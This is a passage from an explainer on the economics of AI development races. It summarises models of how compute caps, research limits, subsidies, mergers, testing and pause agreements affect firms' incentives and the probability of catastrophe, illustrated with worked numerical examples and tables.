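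Suppose two equally advanced firms can grow their profits by 4 percent a year if they race and by 2 percent if they advance only as fast as safety does. If getting ahead of safety always carries the same risk, restraint can last only if that risk is at least 2 percent a year, enough to cancel the extra growth from racing. Now suppose more compute doubles both speeds, so profits can grow by 8 percent a year with racing or 4 percent without it. The risk needed to sustain restraint rises to 4 percent a year. A 3 percent risk would have been enough before but no longer is, even though safety has sped up in proportion.

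For the threshold to stay at 2 percent, compute would have to add as many percentage points to the growth rate of safety as to that of racing, making the two rates 8 and 6 percent. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours restraint, all else equal, but a general expansion of compute would probably change other things too.

Both firms may race even when the risk is high enough to make restraint possible, because each expects the other to race. The risk must be even higher to rule out permanent racing.

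*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each release an AI system immediately or spend another period testing it. A simple example shows how firms can release early even when tests are perfect, so using more compute to improve testing may not prevent premature releases.

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that both firms' systems are safe and a 20 percent chance that both are unsafe. A firm that releases now earns 10 if its system is safe and loses 50 if it is unsafe, for an average loss of 2. If both firms wait for the test results, each earns 10 in the next period if the systems are safe, or 8 on average. But if only one releases early, it gains customers and earns 15 in the next period, leaving 5 for its rival.

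| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 8 | 4 |
| Firm releases early | 10 | 6 |

Each firm does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does, so each ends up with 6 instead of 8. When tests are poor, the firms may have the opposite problem, with each waiting for the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Choi and colleagues find that more precise tests can make premature release more or less likely. Extra compute for testing is therefore more useful if the advantage of releasing first also shrinks.

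### Compute caps

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, capping every firm's resources delays AGI but makes it more dangerous when there are fewer firms than the critical number. In the simplified example, cutting firms' resources from 10 to 4 raises the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe from 21.4 to 22.4 percent when there are two firms, but lowers it from 28.2 to 27.8 percent when there are five.

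The case for a cap looks better over a fixed period, because AGI may not arrive in that time. For the two firms, a cap lowers the chance of a catastrophe within five years from about 19 to 13 percent. A government might accept a slightly higher eventual risk if it could use the delay to prepare, for example by developing better ways to control AI. The example leaves out such preparation.

A cap may also have little effect if developers can move compute into research from other uses. In Gan's model, if all three labs had half as much compute throughout the takeoff, they would raise their research share to the maximum of 95 percent. By the model's equations, the takeoff would last 18.3 months instead of 18. If the cap left them only a quarter of their compute, they could no longer make up the difference, and the takeoff would last about 22 months, with about a 65 percent chance of catastrophe.

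Real developers depend on revenue from customers, which the labs in Gan's paper ignore, so they would probably cut research as well as customer services. How much they cut would depend on the value of compute outside the race.

A limit on capability research avoids this problem but requires a regulator to know how developers use their chips. Gan calculates that, if the limit may delay the takeoff by no more than a year, the best common limit would set the research share at 7.7 percent and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent.

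The limit would also have to cover every lab. If only one of Gan's three labs adopted the common rule's share of 0.06 percent, its rivals would cut their shares only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would be 57 percent. The reduction in that probability would be 27 percent of what the common rule achieves. UChicago Harris reports a more encouraging finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to safety. Gan's figures suggest that this response may be too small for one firm to make the race safe.

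Raising the price of compute is another way to restrict it. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a higher price makes identical developers safer only when θ is above α/β. Below that level, the higher price reduces safety by more than the slower progress improves it.

Compute growth can also undermine an agreement to pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that stop advancing their AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. At first, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly broke the agreement. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months because it could use many more chips. The other country would have less time to notice and respond, so both would need to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, voluntary cooperation can last until about month 19.

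A limit on new chips during the pause would slow this process. Unequal stocks of chips also help, since a follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much compute as the leader. Restricting a follower's chips could therefore make an agreement easier to enforce, if the follower is still willing to sign it.

A country that restrains only its own developers may not reduce global danger. In the same paper, some domestic rules lower the leader's probability of catastrophe but raise the global probability when the follower keeps racing. These rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability.

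### Subsidies

A large enough subsidy for one developer's compute can make everyone safer. Jensen and colleagues find that the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100 percent as that developer's compute becomes almost free. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can win easily and devote its cheap compute to safety. A moderate subsidy can make everyone less safe, because it encourages the developer to pursue performance while its rivals are still close.

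The result for very large subsidies assumes that the developer only wants to win. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that it would not strictly hold for a developer that also values capability for its own sake. Such a developer might use free compute to build something more dangerous even after its rivals had given up.

Governments can rarely offer almost unlimited compute, so they may have to choose between helping a developer that is ahead and one that is behind. Jensen and colleagues compare two developers, one twice as productive as the other, and halve the price of compute for one of them. The better choice depends on how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, and on whose system can cause a disaster.

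| Effect of performance on safety | Either developer can cause a disaster | Only the winner can cause a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Makes safety much harder (high θ) | Help the leader | Help the leader |
| Makes safety no harder (θ around zero) | Help the laggard | Help the leader |
| Makes safety much easier (θ below −1) | Help the laggard | Help the laggard |

When improving performance makes safety much harder to achieve, two evenly matched developers both cut corners on safety. Subsidizing the leader widens the gap between them, so the leader is under less pressure to cut corners. When developers can improve performance and safety together, they are willing to invest in safety even in a close race. Subsidizing the leader may then do harm, because the laggard cuts corners to keep up.

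The table shows which developer a government should subsidize if it subsidizes one, but at very high θ, subsidizing neither is better. In a contest between two rivals, helping the laggard can also raise the leader's spending, so a subsidy that improves safety may still intensify the race.

Subsidizing the more cautious developer is not always the better choice. Jensen and colleagues first define a cautious developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing this developer is better than subsidizing its rival when the rival thinks safety is very easy. When their views are closer, subsidizing the cautious developer can do more harm than subsidizing the rival.

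The paper also considers a developer that is cautious because it would lose more in a disaster. In that case, it is often better to subsidise the less cautious rival. A lead reduces the pressure on the rival to cut corners, while the cautious developer keeps most of its safety effort even when it falls behind. Following this advice would be risky if a government misjudged how either developer would respond, and it would reward developers for appearing reckless.

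A government could instead build AI itself. UChicago Harris reports that a public project designed to prioritise safety could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private developers to be more cautious. But the project would also add a competitor, so the benefit depends on the government keeping it cautious when private firms are ahead. That might be difficult if the government feared losing to another country.

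### Mergers

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, dividing the same resources among fewer firms makes the race slower and safer. Suppose the industry in the simplified example has 10 units of resources in total.

| How the 10 units are divided | Catastrophe risk | Average wait for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Five firms with 2 each | 27.3% | 3.7 years |
| Two firms with 5 each | 22.1% | 4.5 years |
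| One firm with 10 | 14.5% | 6.9 years |

Gan's model gives a larger effect. With two labs instead of three, the research share falls from 50 to 11 percent, the takeoff lasts 28 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53 percent. Gan assumes that each remaining lab has the same compute as before. If the two labs took over the third lab's chips, the equations imply that speed and danger would not change, because each lab would put a smaller share of its compute into research.

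Mergers can also change whether more compute raises or lowers risk. In the simplified example, doubling the resources of five firms from 2 to 4 each raises the risk from 27.3 to 27.8 percent. If the five firms had first merged into two, doubling their resources from 5 to 10 each would lower the risk from 22.1 to 21.4 percent. Dziuda similarly suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

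In this example, the gain from the extra resources is less than one percentage point, compared with more than five from the mergers. A large subsidy would be hard to justify on this basis alone, particularly since mergers can raise prices and reduce choice for customers. A single firm might also take less care than the model predicts if it expected the public to bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

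The number of firms includes foreign rivals. If a country merges its three developers into two while two others keep racing abroad, the total falls from five to four. That would reduce the danger somewhat, but four is still above the critical number in the example, so giving all four firms more compute would make AGI more dangerous.
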